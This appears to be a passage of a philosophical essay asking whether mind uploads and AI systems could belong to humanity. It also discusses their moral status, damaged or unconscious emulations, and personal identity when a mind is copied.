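| Unconscious machines replace everyone | Yes | No | Yes, if successors ought to be conscious |

Torres uses these distinctions to criticise transhumanists and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. Torres argues that they ultimately care only about final and normative extinction, and that many would welcome terminal extinction if the successors were good enough. This description is hostile and fits some of them better than others. Moravec is cheerful about the prospect, while Bostrom claims only that a change of species need not be a catastrophe. But Torres is right that, of two people who both want to prevent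 human extinction, one may be working to bring about a future of uploads that the other is trying to prevent.

### Finneron-Burns's case for human bodies

Finneron-Burns thinks replacement by uploads would end humanity. She starts from the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings taken together. She then describes three scenarios in which human beings survive but, in her view, humanity does not.

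- *Last Man Standing*: A catastrophe leaves very few people, perhaps one man and one woman. They can feed themselves and have children, but they can't rebuild the population.
- *The Stupid Virus*: A virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. People live on without complex language, art or science.
- *Hell on Earth*: Everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government.

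She doubts that the survival of a few happy people in the first scenario would comfort anyone who worries about extinction. Even Bostrom counts a future in which a small population barely survives in misery as an existential catastrophe. For the second scenario, she appeals to people Derek Parfit described, who care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. For them, the virus would destroy everything that made extinction worth preventing. In the third, nobody flourishes in the way that writers such as Ord seem to have in mind when they talk about humanity's future.

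These cases suggest that humanity consists of what people can do and how well they live, rather than of people. If so, humanity could continue without any people. Finneron-Burns imagines that we have all uploaded our minds to robots, or that conscious AI has taken our place. The machines have emotions and a culture, and they keep making discoveries. They don't fall ill or feel physical pain, and they have plenty of time for "robot games and leisure". If only abilities and flourishing matter, humanity would be doing better than ever. She cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who concluded in 2017 that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives could have our resources.

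Finneron-Burns suspects that many people would reject this because they want the thinking and the flourishing to happen in human bodies. She accepts that they need to explain why bodies matter, and suggests they could borrow from Bernard Williams, whose defence of a preference for human beings was also discussed under the species view. She uses his distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. From the cosmic point of view, it doesn't matter whether a human or a robot writes the next great symphony, but it may matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

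She concludes that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity ends in all three of her scenarios. It also ends if uploads or AI systems replace us, even ones that can do everything we can. She considers a future with intelligent machines and no people no better than extinction.

### Problems with the argument for bodies

The appeal to kinship doesn't clearly support favouring people with human bodies over uploads. If Mara's upload remembers teaching her daughter to swim, the daughter may feel much closer to it than to a stranger with a human body. Finneron-Burns considers uploads and newly designed AI systems together, but people might well feel kinship with the uploads and not with the AI systems. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that our main reasons for prolonging the species are partial and will come from the attachments and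 projects of its last few generations. If those generations include people whose parents and friends have uploaded, their attachments may give them reasons to continue a humanity that includes uploads.

Judgements about cases don't clearly support requiring a biological body either. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a distant future with no human organisms but billions of emulated minds. The minds originate from scans of human beings, and each still has a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Mogensen suggests that these people are human "in some meaningful sense", and expects many of us to see this outcome as very different in value from ordinary extinction. Finneron-Burns's definition implies that humanity has ended in this case. She defends the definition partly on the grounds that it gives plausible verdicts,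 but her opponents dispute this one.

Her three scenarios may also show less than she thinks. If someone found a cure for the Stupid Virus, or the world government fell, we would probably say that humanity had recovered, and extinct things don't normally recover. It seems more natural to say that in these scenarios humanity survives in a terrible state. Johann Frick, whose *On the survival of humanity* (2017) defends the idea that humanity is valuable for its own sake, writes that this value gives us reason to ensure that humanity flourishes and doesn't just "grimly soldier on", which suggests that it could survive without flourishing. Finneron-Burns notices that flourishing might be part of what humanity is, or might only be what makes humanity worth preserving.

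More importantly for Mara's upload, Finneron-Burns defines the collective, not what makes someone a member of it. Killing a woman infected with the Stupid Virus would still be killing a human being, even if "humanity" had ended in some grander sense. So members can't be required to have reason or to flourish, and Finneron-Burns would need a separate argument to show that they must have a human body.

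She might find it in her comparison with a forest. We can protect the Great Sphinx without making more sphinxes, but we can't keep a forest going without planting trees, because trees die. Humanity needs new people for the same reason. One could add that humanity needs human bodies just as a forest needs trees. However, a wood can change over the centuries from mostly oak to mostly beech and still be the same wood. If a company felled it and put up wind turbines, nobody would call the result the same wood. We can't tell from the comparison whether uploads are more like the beeches or the turbines.

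### Frick's forgetful generations

Frick describes a case that challenges purely biological definitions of humanity. In it, human beings continue to exist, but each generation does not know that earlier ones existed and has to start from scratch. The species survives, he writes, "but a lot of what we mean by ‘humanity’ is lost". Finneron-Burns takes him to mean that humanity includes people's connections to past and future people and their knowledge of what others have done.

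If she is right, unbroken biological descent is not enough to continue humanity in the fullest sense. A society of uploads could do better in this respect than Frick's generations, because uploads could remember their grandparents, finish their predecessors' research and feel ashamed of their country's crimes. But every member of a forgetful generation is plainly a human being. The case therefore supports the idea that humanity as a whole is partly a shared history, but doesn't show that a being becomes human by taking part in that history.

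### Who else would belong

The broader definitions include much more than uploads. Suppose that everyone dies, and that tens of millions of years later the descendants of raccoons develop language and build cities. They would be intelligent and come from Earth, so they would meet Bostrom's definition. In 2009 he wrote that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of the future of humanity, which seems right, but the phrase "Earth-originating" doesn't exclude it. Requiring some shared ancestry wouldn't exclude it either, because raccoons and human beings have common ancestors.

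Grilo accepts the wider reading and draws a striking conclusion from it. He considers a repeat of the mass extinction that killed off the dinosaurs, and supposes that it kills every human being. He assumes that the wait for another intelligent, sentient species follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 132 million years, and that such a species would have a billion years in which to evolve. The chance that none would appear is then

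e^(−1000/132) ≈ 0.05%.

So he thinks that even if such an event killed everyone, it would almost certainly not be an existential catastrophe. The figure depends heavily on his guess about how easily intelligence evolves. But even if that guess is right, the raccoons' descendants would have replaced humanity rather than continued it.

Torres raises a grimmer case in the 2025 paper, in which a superintelligent AI kills everyone on Earth. The AI is intelligent and came from Earth, so on Bostrom's definition "humanity" still exists and human extinction has not occurred. The same follows on Greaves and MacAskill's definition if the AI counts as our descendant and has at least our moral status. Torres says the event would then be "more like genocide than omnicide", where omnicide means the killing of everyone. Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill would certainly still call it a horrible catastrophe,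 but it would be very strange to describe the AI as a surviving member of the group it had wiped out.

Ord's phrase "give rise to" has a similar problem with less violent machines. Engineers made today's language models and trained them on an enormous amount of human writing. If being made by human beings is enough, then any such model that became a moral agent would belong to humanity. Some people might be happy with that. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites a *Business Insider* report that the Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. But if every sufficiently able machine belongs, it makes no difference that Mara's upload came from Mara, and the upload would have the same claim to membership as a customer-service program that was a moral agent.

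One could try to narrow the group by requiring better qualities. *Should The Future Be Human?* lists features that would make AI systems more acceptable as successors, including consciousness, separate individuals, and an interest in art, science and philosophy. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would lack most of them. But the post also imagines a fleet of advanced aliens, conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, coming to kill us and take our resources. We would still be right to resist them, which the post explains by our rights to life, liberty and property, without appealing to species. Good qualities also can't make a being human, since the aliens have them and are not members of humanity. The descent view therefore needs a narrower account of descent to include the uploads and exclude the aliens.

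### Copying a particular person

An upload gets the organisation of its mind from one human being, whereas a general language model learns from the writing of millions of people and reproduces nobody's mind. So a defender could say that membership passes from a human being to any complete copy of their mind. This would include the uploads in cases (b) and (c) and exclude ordinary AI systems. It would also exclude the model trained on Mara's letters, because the company copied what she wrote and not the mental processes that produced it.

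This is a principled place to draw the line if the organisation of someone's mind is central to their being human. Scanning would pass on the structure that makes a human mind, much as reproduction passes on the genes that build a human body. The copy must be complete, because a company might copy only the part of Mara's brain that recognises faces and use it in a security camera, which would be no more a human being than a flask of HeLa cells is.

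However, the rule has trouble with later generations. Suppose each upload makes a slightly edited copy of itself, and after a thousand rounds the result has no affection, no sense of self and no interest in anything except prime numbers. If every nearly complete copy of a member is a member, this creature is human. Biological descent has the same problem, since small changes also led from fish to us. A defender could require some lasting similarity to present-day people, but any exact limit would be arbitrary.

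The rule may also exclude the child of two uploads. If the parents made it by combining large parts of their own minds, the process could count as a digital form of reproduction. If they designed it from scratch, it is not a copy of anyone, and any case for including it would have to rest on how they raised it.

### Upbringing

Adoption makes a child a full member of a family without a genetic connection. Perhaps a new digital mind could join humanity in a similar way, by growing up among people who care for it, teach it a language and expect it to keep its promises. Mara's upload would also qualify, since it inherits the effects of her upbringing.

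But adoption brings a child into a family, not into humanity. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and nobody concluded that the chimpanzees had become human. A child who grew up alone in a forest would still be human. A defender might reply that a chimpanzee can't learn enough from its carers, and that a digital child could. The digital child would then qualify partly because of its abilities, whereas the child in the forest would qualify because of its parents.

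A test based on upbringing would not necessarily exclude AI systems either. Training on text is not much like being raised, because nobody in the text is talking to the model or caring for it, but a family could spend twenty years bringing up a robot. If the robot came to love them and argue with them about politics, it might have as good a claim to membership in humanity as the uploads' child. Someone who takes upbringing seriously should probably accept this. A particular machine's membership would then depend on how people had treated it, which is odd if we are supposed to use membership to decide how we ought to treat it.

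### Shared memory

Frick's case suggests that people belong to humanity partly by knowing its past as their own. Uploads would remember living as human beings, and the child of two uploads could learn family stories as any child does. But a language model is trained on more historical writing than any person has read, so if knowing about the past is enough, the model belongs to humanity too.

Memories of having taken part in human life are a poor test for admitting individuals, though memory may help hold the group together over time. The test would admit Mara's upload, who remembers her wedding, and exclude the model, which has only read about weddings. But it would also exclude newborns and patients who have lost all their memories. It would exclude the uploads' child when it first started running, which would be no fairer than excluding a newborn.

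### Endorsement by earlier generations

Some people take a position between Bostrom's and Finneron-Burns's and think that how the change happens matters most. They prefer their own kind much as they prefer their own families. They would not let anyone sterilise their relatives to make room for cleverer, kinder strangers, and they object to replacing humanity with AI for the same reason. But they accept very gradual change if each generation comes from the last and endorses it.

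Our evolution from apes is a rough model of this kind of descent. It would have been different if the apes had farmed llamas for meat, and the llamas had grown clever, peacefully sterilised the apes and taken over. Even if the llamas were morally excellent, they would not have been the apes' descendants.

Faithful uploads might qualify on this view. A family could move into a computer and live there for many generations at high speed. If the uploads were the same sort of people, living equally real lives, their descendants would have come about in an acceptable way. It matters that everyone along the way lives a full life, because parents value their children for their own sake, not just as a means of getting grandchildren.

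Mogensen describes a related idea that focuses on values. We might count future beings as human if we could ratify the steps that led from us to them, even if their minds and bodies were very unlike ours, "provided that they become alien for the right reasons". We could ratify a change in which later generations gave up cruelty because they understood what was wrong with it, but not one in which a company edited out their objections to its products. Mogensen contrasts this with defining humanity by similarity to existing people, which would suit someone who mainly wants to conserve valuable things that already exist.

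Requiring endorsement would exclude the creature that cares only about prime numbers, unless every generation approved of its own step towards that creature. This could happen even if the first generation would be horrified by the last, because each might be happy with its own children. People can also be manipulated into approving of almost anything, so Mogensen's version needs an account of good reasons for approval, and defenders will disagree about what those are.

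A deeper problem is that endorsement seems to determine whether a change is legitimate, not who is human. A man whose parents disown him is no less human for it. If criminals scanned Mara without her permission, they would have wronged her, but her upload would be no less human than one she had asked for. And if everybody freely voted to leave the Earth to kindly aliens, the vote would not make the aliens human. The middle position avoids this result only because it also requires each generation to *come from* the one before, and that relation still needs explaining.

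The table compares the four relations.

| Relation to earlier members | Mara's complete upload | AI trained on general human writing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a particular mind | Included | Excluded | Has no clear limit on later editing, and leaves out minds that uploads design |
| Upbringing | Included, through Mara's childhood | Excluded unless people raise it | A child who grows up alone is still human |
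| Shared memory | Included | Included if knowledge of history is enough | Newborns have no such memories |
| Endorsement | Included if earlier people approve | Included if earlier people approve | A disowned child is still human |

Of the four, copying is the most plausible form of descent because only it resembles the way parents pass on their nature to a child. Upbringing could then extend the line to new minds that uploads make partly from themselves. Like every definition of a species, this one would leave some borderline cases.

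### Whether members must have moral status already

Even a good account of descent needs a condition on what the descendants are like, or machines that felt and understood nothing could continue the line. Greaves and MacAskill require descendants to have moral status at least comparable to ours. This works well for their purpose, but it is circular as an explanation of why uploads would have human standing. If a descendant must already have a status like ours to count as human, being human can't be what gives it that status.

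The requirement may also exclude a badly damaged upload that can't reason. A human infant with equally severe impairments doesn't have to meet it, because the infant belongs to *Homo sapiens*.

A defender could instead apply the condition to the line as a whole, so that humanity is a line of descent whose members normally reason and care about one another. Anyone who comes from it in the right way would then belong, whatever their own abilities. The damaged upload would be human for the same reason as the infant. This is the most attractive form of the descent view, but it is a kind-based account that replaces the species with a lineage, so it faces the usual objection that the abilities of others shouldn't decide how we treat someone.

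## The view that membership in humanity does no moral work

Every account of membership in humanity faces the objection that species, kind or ancestry is a poor reason for protecting someone. One response is to stop asking whether uploads are human. On an abilities-based view, a being's moral status depends only on what it can experience and do. Mara has full moral status because she feels, reasons and makes plans, and an upload that does all this has the same status. Calling the upload human may be correct, but on this view it doesn't change how anyone should treat it.

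### Two principles of non-discrimination

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose two principles that would make membership irrelevant. Both concern pairs of beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience.

- Substrate non-discrimination: if the two differ only in the substrate that implements them, such as neurons or silicon, their moral status is the same.
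- Ontogeny non-discrimination: if the two differ only in how they came into existence, their moral status is the same.

Defenders of the substrate principle compare substrate to skin colour. The principle doesn't imply that a computer could be conscious. If silicon could not support experience, substrate would matter, but only because it would determine whether a being could have experiences.

Under the ontogeny principle, descent does not affect moral status. Suppose engineers who have never heard of Mara design a mind that happens to match her upload in function and experience. If scanning passes on membership in humanity, only the upload is human, because only the upload comes from a human being. But the principle gives both minds the same status. Defenders of descent could still call only the upload "human", but the word would give it no extra protection.

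Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that people used to think bloodline or caste determined someone's moral status, and that hardly anyone now thinks a child conceived by in vitro fertilisation has a lower status. Even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby.

*Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* gave an earlier version of the idea, that a being's origin does not affect its status. That is too simple, because an origin can affect what a being is like. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a procedure that causes a fetus to develop without a brain. The procedure affects the child's status only through its result, and a child with the same condition from natural causes would have the same status.

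Equal status doesn't require equal treatment. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) note that a hospital might give a scarce treatment to the younger of two patients because she would benefit more, and that parents owe their own children things they don't owe others. Mara's daughter might similarly owe the upload more than she owes its accidental twin.

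### The argument from relevant differences

The two principles state a view about moral status more than they argue for it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) offer an argument in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. By "AI" they mean human-grade AI, which reasons like us and has a similar capacity for joy and suffering.

1. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, some relevant difference between them must explain why.
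2. There could be AIs that don't differ from human beings in any relevant respect.
3. So there could be AIs that deserve about as much moral consideration as human beings.

The first premise is hard to deny, because without it two people could be alike in every way that matters and one could still deserve less. The second depends on what counts as relevant. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant. Psychological properties include abilities and experiences. Social properties include relationships such as being someone's parent or a citizen, even if neither party is aware of them. A being's body and materials matter only if they affect these properties.

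Suppose the company that runs Mara's upload wants to delete it and reuse the server. If killing Mara would have been wrong, the first premise requires the company to name a relevant difference between her and the upload. It might try several:

- "It runs on silicon." This is irrelevant unless silicon changes what the upload thinks or feels.
- "It isn't Mara." Her neighbour isn't Mara either, and the company may not kill him.
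- "It isn't one of us." Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a society in which some people, without knowing it, have artificial brains that work just like natural ones. Demoting those people after a test revealed the difference would be a cruel mistake.
- "We made it." They compare this excuse with that of a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they would rather buy a boat. The boy owes his existence to his parents, but that makes them more responsible for him.
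- "It doesn't feel anything." This would be a relevant difference if it were true.

The second premise is only that some AIs *could* be relevantly similar to us. A complete and conscious upload is an excellent candidate, because its psychology would be copied from a human being's rather than merely resembling it.

Kind theorists will reply that the company has left out the most important difference, namely what kind of thing the upload is. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider an Aristotelian who says that AIs have a different natural purpose from human beings. They find this view unattractive unless the difference in purpose comes with a psychological or social one. Defenders of the substance view will think that this assumes the point in dispute. But the society with hidden artificial brains is a serious difficulty for them, because they have to say that some of its members may have lacked a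 rational nature all along, although nobody noticed anything missing.

Allowing social properties to count also carries a risk. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept, with some worry, that other people's opinions of a being's status might be relevant to that status. If so, the company could teach the public to despise the upload and so weaken its claim.

Their second argument closely follows case (a). Replacing a small part of someone's brain with an artificial part doesn't reduce her rights if the new part makes the same contribution to her psychology and her relationships don't change. Surgeons could repeat this until nothing natural was left, so a wholly artificial being could have the same rights as a natural human being. The argument assumes, as Chalmers argues, that consciousness survives the replacements, but it doesn't depend on a theory of what makes someone human.

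### Emulations as a reference case

If abilities and experiences determine status, a verdict about uploads should also bear on other digital minds. *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, a recent online essay, makes this argument. Human beings matter morally because of their mental states, and an emulation copies the computational structures that produce those states. If functionalism is true, the emulation has whatever makes human beings matter. Since it is not biological, biology can't be a requirement. We can then ask which of the relevant structures a language model shares. The essay acknowledges that readers who reject functionalism have no reason to accept the rest.

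The essay uses emulations to test possible requirements for moral standing. It argues that continuity is not required, because tormenting one emulation for a few minutes and then switching to another would still be wrong. If a language model keeps no memories between conversations, that would not by itself rule out moral standing. The essay concludes that the most important feature is valence, the capacity for states to feel good or bad. It cites research in which language models' internal representations of emotions had a geometry like that of human emotions, with dimensions such as pleasantness and arousal. It treats this geometry as necessary for moral standing but not sufficient.

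One commenter objected that the essay assumes, without proving it, that human-like emotions are necessary for moral standing. That seems right. If an emulation would have moral standing, then being a computational copy of a human mind is enough for standing, but a very different mind might have it without human-like emotions. Another commenter imagined Vulcans with rich experiences but no valence, and doubted that it would be permissible to kill five of them to save one human.

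Bradley and Saad also start with an emulation, Emma, partly because nobody yet has a financial reason to dismiss her interests. They think it reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They think it unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1% chance that her interests matter at least as much as an ordinary human's. In their view, even a 1% chance means that what her makers do to her needs a justification. They then extend their conclusions to Antony, an imagined AI system of 2030 with sensors, a body and a continually updated picture of the world.

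Arguments that extend moral standing from emulations to other AI systems work only if membership in humanity makes no moral difference. If Mara's upload had its standing because it came from a human being, a language model could share every structure of the upload's emotions and still lack that standing.

### The damaged emulation

A damaged upload is a better test of whether membership in humanity matters than a lucid one, which may have full moral status whether or not it is human. Suppose Mara's upload runs well for five years, until a storage fault destroys much of it. It can no longer reason or recognise anyone, including Mara's daughter, but it still has experiences. It becomes frightened when its simulated room goes dark and calms down when someone plays a song Mara used to sing. A woman with dementia in a nursing home has lost the same abilities and has the same fears and comforts.

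On an abilities-based view, the damaged upload has less than full status. On a kind-based view, the woman has full status, and so does the upload if it is human.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principles together imply that the woman and the damaged upload have the same status, though they don't settle how much. Surgeons could replace a third patient's brain and body with electronics before she suffered the same losses. If her function and experience match the woman's, the two differ only in substrate. If the damaged upload has a similar artificial body, it differs from the third patient only in how it came into existence. So all three have the same status. Anyone who accepts both principles must either raise the upload to the status people ordinarily give the woman or lower the woman to the upload's status.

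Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that an AI with both sentience and the reasoning of a normal adult would have full moral status, while one with only sentience would be more like a living animal, which it is wrong to hurt without a strong reason. They mention that some philosophers would protect impaired human beings by appeal to their kind or their relationships, but set these proposals aside. Schwitzgebel and Garza also set aside cases of impairment. Both sets of arguments are therefore strongest for lucid uploads and least developed for the cases that led philosophers to appeal to kinds.

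Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give our convictions about people with severe cognitive disabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, Eva Kittay would let no argument overturn the conviction that it is terribly wrong to perform painful and dangerous experiments on someone who can't consent to them or benefit from them. Jeff McMahan thinks that even firm convictions are open to criticism, and Peter Singer gives them no presumptive authority.

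### Why origin should not rescue it

Someone who bases moral status on abilities can first argue that a being with low status is still owed some protection. The damaged upload can suffer, so it is wrong to frighten it for fun. The company that made it and Mara's daughter may also have special duties to look after it, because its origin can determine who owes it care without raising its status.

The defender can then compare the damaged upload with a mind that has no human origin. Suppose engineers trying to design a mind from scratch accidentally produce a broken program with exactly the same function and experience as the upload, including the same fear of the dark. The upload has no more to lose than the program does, so it is hard to say what we could owe only to the upload, for its own sake, just because it came from a scan of a woman's brain.

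The twins do differ in one way that an abilities theorist might count. Only the upload had five years of lucid life, during which it might have asked people to look after it. Schwitzgebel and Garza allow past psychological properties to affect status, giving the example of a brain-injured person. They also count what a being would have been like in other circumstances. So their view could protect the damaged upload without calling it human. An emulation that was faulty from its first run would have a weaker claim, because it has no lucid past unless Mara's counts as its own.

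In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) suggests that most people who seem to favour their own species really hold "modal personism", the view that someone who could have been a person matters more for that reason. This view would give an impaired human being a somewhat higher status than an animal with similar abilities. A faulty emulation could also qualify, since it would have been a person if the scan had gone slightly better. Kagan is not confident that the view is defensible.

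DeGrazia compares such a being to an American football kicker who might have scored a field goal but missed, so his team gets no points. The comparison works well against the bare claim that unrealised possibilities count. It works less well against the thought that something has gone badly for the impaired person, because people don't pity a missed kick for its own sake.

McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, objects that Kagan's official definition covers only beings that can no longer become persons. It is odd to give someone credit for lost potential but not for potential they still have. The result is even odder for the damaged upload. If an engineer found an old backup that could repair it, the upload would stop being a modal person under that definition, even though its prospects had improved.

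Kagan mentions the option of including beings that still have the potential to become persons. McMahan replies that some animals might then qualify too, since a future gene treatment might gradually turn a dog into a person. Software makes the problem worse, because engineers could rewrite a payroll program into an emulation of Mara. Bostrom and Shulman have a sensible answer to this kind of worry. They say that being able to turn a boulder into a superintelligence wouldn't give every boulder the relevant potential, which also depends on how close a thing already is to what it could become. The damaged upload is much closer to being a person than the payroll program is. Even so, loading the backup might replace the upload with a new individual instead of curing it.

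Relationships may also raise a being's moral status. Bostrom and Shulman cite Mary Anne Warren's view that pets and human babies have a higher status than their own capacities would give them, because of their relationships with beings of higher status. If Mara's daughter visits the damaged upload every Sunday, the visits might raise its status in the same way. But a patient without visitors should be as safe as one with a large family, and relationships alone don't guarantee that.

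### Whether kinds protect the patient and the emulation alike

People who base moral status on kind can argue for treating the woman and the upload alike. Nobody thinks it is a misfortune for a healthy mouse that it can't reason, but the damaged upload's condition does seem to be a misfortune. One explanation is that the upload is a human mind, and human minds are supposed to reason. The woman's condition is a misfortune for the same reason, so if her kind gives her full moral status, the upload's kind gives it full moral status too.

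An abilities theorist can explain this misfortune by what the upload has lost, without mentioning its kind. That explanation doesn't work for the emulation that never functioned properly. But it is also less clear that this emulation has suffered a misfortune, because one could see it either as a stunted human mind or as a program that didn't work.

Other defenders of kinds will treat the woman and the upload differently. On the species view, the woman is a sick human animal, whereas the upload was never an animal. Lee's account probably separates them too. He credits severely impaired infants with a capacity to reason because they began by developing themselves towards it, and an emulation doesn't grow its own brain. This position is consistent, but it means that the upload had full status, if it ever did, only through its abilities and lost that status in the storage fault, while the woman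 kept hers after an equal loss.

A more cautious defender could point out that kind-based accounts get much of their support from firm convictions about impaired human beings. There are no comparable convictions about damaged emulations, because nobody has lived with one. That is a good reason to be less sure about the upload than about the woman, but it is not the relevant difference between them that Schwitzgebel and Garza's first premise requires.

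The table gives the verdicts for the woman and for both kinds of damaged emulation, assuming that all three are conscious.

| What determines status | Woman with dementia | Upload damaged after five lucid years | Emulation faulty from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present abilities only | Less than full | Less than full | Less than full |
| Abilities, including what might have been (Kagan) | Above an animal with similar abilities | The same as the woman | The same, if a slightly better scan would have worked |
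| Being a human organism | Full | Not through its species | Not through its species |
| Being a human mind, even an impaired one | Full | Full | Full, if enough of a human mind is there |

The last column could matter a great deal in practice, because early emulations would probably fail often. Bradley and Saad say that Emma's makers may wrong many distinct persons by deleting early versions of her, including during her dysfunctional stages. But they also say it would be a stretch to credit her with beliefs or desires at the very beginning. If so, the common judgement that destroying a person wrongs them doesn't obviously apply to those first versions. A kind-based account could explain why deleting them was wrong, but it might also imply that routine debugging involves many killings.

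### The unconscious emulation

Suppose the scan is perfect and the emulation does everything Mara did, including keeping promises, complaining about politicians and comforting her daughter, but it isn't conscious. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principles don't apply to Mara and this emulation, because the two don't have the same conscious experience. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether a person without sentience would have any moral status, and note that the question has received little attention.

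People who base moral status on abilities have to decide which abilities count. If status requires experience, deleting an emulation that has no experiences can't wrong it, because nothing is good or bad from its point of view. McMahan's account of identity also implies that such an emulation couldn't be one of us, since he argues that each of us is essentially a being with the capacity for consciousness.

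Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, defend the opposite answer. They use John Rawls's political conception of the person, which requires only two "moral powers", a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an unconscious AI could in principle be a person with a status like ours, although they don't think any current system qualifies. They add that artificial persons might have very different claims from ours, because such persons would differ from us in, for example, what they need to continue existing.

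An unconscious emulation of Mara could be a strong candidate for having the two powers, since it would argue about fairness and revise its plans as she did. But if someone treated those powers as the test of moral status in general, the emulation would have full status while the woman with dementia, who can feel fear, would not. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that we owe people more than pleasant feelings, but it doesn't follow that we owe the same to something that has no feelings.

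Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, argue more cautiously that a system with a sufficiently developed functional self is a *candidate* for moral concern while we remain uncertain about its consciousness. They define a functional self as an organisation of self-attribution, autobiographical memory, beliefs about oneself, and goals that together guide behaviour. Its identity depends on its present contents and what they do, whatever their causal history. An exact emulation of Mara would therefore have the same functional self as she had at the time of the scan, even if it were unconscious, and so would a mind that matched her by coincidence. The case for moral concern is much weaker once we know that the emulation is unconscious, unless desires or projects can matter without experience.

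Some theories of welfare allow a being to have welfare without experience. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, lists desires, reflective agency and states that function like experiences among the possible grounds for it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom note that Kagan's later work discusses moral status for unconscious agents. DeGrazia thinks Kagan accepts too quickly that beings without sentience can have interests.

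Kind theorists face a parallel choice. Lee gives full status to infants with anencephaly, who may never be conscious. If the unconscious emulation is human, Lee seems to have to give it full status too. A defender can reply that a human mind must be conscious, so the emulation only imitates one, while the infant is human as an organism and doesn't need to qualify as a mind. But anyone who gives this reply can no longer say that everything descended from a human mind by copying is human.

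In practice, it would be very hard to discover that such an emulation was unconscious. It would insist that it was conscious, in the words Mara would use, and neuroscientists would find that it had the same causal organisation as her brain. Bradley and Saad compare such a being to a coma patient who is probably conscious. Harming the patient would be wrong even if the patient turned out to have felt nothing.

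Membership may still be useful as evidence of consciousness. Nobody asks Mara's neighbour to prove that he is conscious, partly because he has a brain like everyone else's. An upload shares a human brain's organisation but not its material, so its human origin gives us some reason to think it feels, though less than we have for the neighbour. An abilities theorist can accept this without accepting that being human matters in itself.

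## What follows when one person has several copies

After the harmless scan in case (c), both the copy in the computer and the woman who climbs out of the scanner remember Mara's wedding and mean to ring her daughter on Sunday. If psychological continuity is enough to make someone Mara, both of them are Mara. But there are two of them, so they can't be the same individual.

### The branching problem

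Destroying the brain doesn't remove the difficulty, because engineers could load the same scan onto two computers. Olson points out that each copy would get its mental life from Mara in the same way, so nothing could make one of them Mara and not the other. They can't both be Mara, because then they would be one and the same, and these two could be playing chess against each other. So neither is Mara. But the same thing would have happened in the first computer if there had been no second one, which suggests that a single upload would not have been Mara either.

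Philosophers who base personal identity on psychological continuity usually answer with a non-branching rule, under which a later being is Mara only if it is psychologically continuous with her and no other being at that time is. She would then survive being uploaded as one copy but not as two.

Olson objects that the rule is arbitrary. Switching on the second computer has no effect on the first, so it is mysterious how doing so could end Mara's existence. She can't logically be both copies, but he doesn't think logic alone could stop her from surviving. The rule's result is even less plausible in case (c). Two beings are then continuous with Mara, so neither is Mara, and a harmless scan has killed her. Olson adds that, for all he knows, Martians are scanning his brain now and running the result. If so, the rule implies that he could cease to exist mid-sentence and be replaced by a new person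 with false memories.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a similar oddity about transplants. Under the rule, you survive if surgeons move half of your brain into a new head and destroy the other half. If they move each half into a different head, you die, although they have preserved more of you.

A defender can say that in case (c) Mara is still the person with the living brain and the copy is somebody new. Most people would probably agree. But Olson asks why material continuity should matter here if, as the defender thinks, Mara can survive a single destructive upload without it. Gustafsson (2018), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, argues that earlier versions of the rule are inadequate and proposes a new one.

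Another answer is that there were two people all along. On the temporal-parts view, they shared every stage of Mara's life up to the scan and then separated, like railway lines that share a track before they diverge. This avoids the contradiction, but it means that how many people there were before the scan depends on what engineers do later.

### Parfit's reply

Parfit thought the puzzle showed something about what we should care about. In *Personal Identity* (1971), he imagines surgeons putting each half of his brain into a different body. He would survive if only one transplant worked, so he asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He compares someone who regards this division as death to a man who thinks that taking a drug to double his remaining years would be death. The only difference is that after division the extra years run at the same time.

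In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit compares two operations. In the Single Case, surgeons destroy half of his brain and transplant the other half, and the man who wakes up is Parfit. In the Double Case, they transplant both halves into different bodies. His relation to each man who wakes up is the same as in the Single Case, so it must still contain whatever matters in survival. But he can't be both men, and nothing makes him one rather than the other, so Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters.

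Parfit's argument concerns halves of a living brain, and at that point in the paper he assumes a view on which a replica made from a scan would not be him. Applying his conclusion to uploads also requires assuming that a scan preserves what matters. Olson doubts this because he would much rather criminals tortured his copy than him.

### Membership without identity

Copies could all be human even if Olson is right, because a new member of a kind need not be the same individual as any earlier member. Identical twins come from one embryo that split. They can't both be that embryo, and nothing seems to make one of them the embryo rather than the other. This branching is much like a double upload, but nobody thinks it makes either twin less human. So a thousand copies of Mara might all be human, though at most one of them is Mara.

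Most accounts of humanity can apply the same standard to each copy. If one running copy has a rational nature, so do the others. If copying a mind passes on membership, it does so for every copy, as birth does for every sibling. On an abilities-based view, each copy's status depends on its own abilities, whether or not it is a member of humanity.

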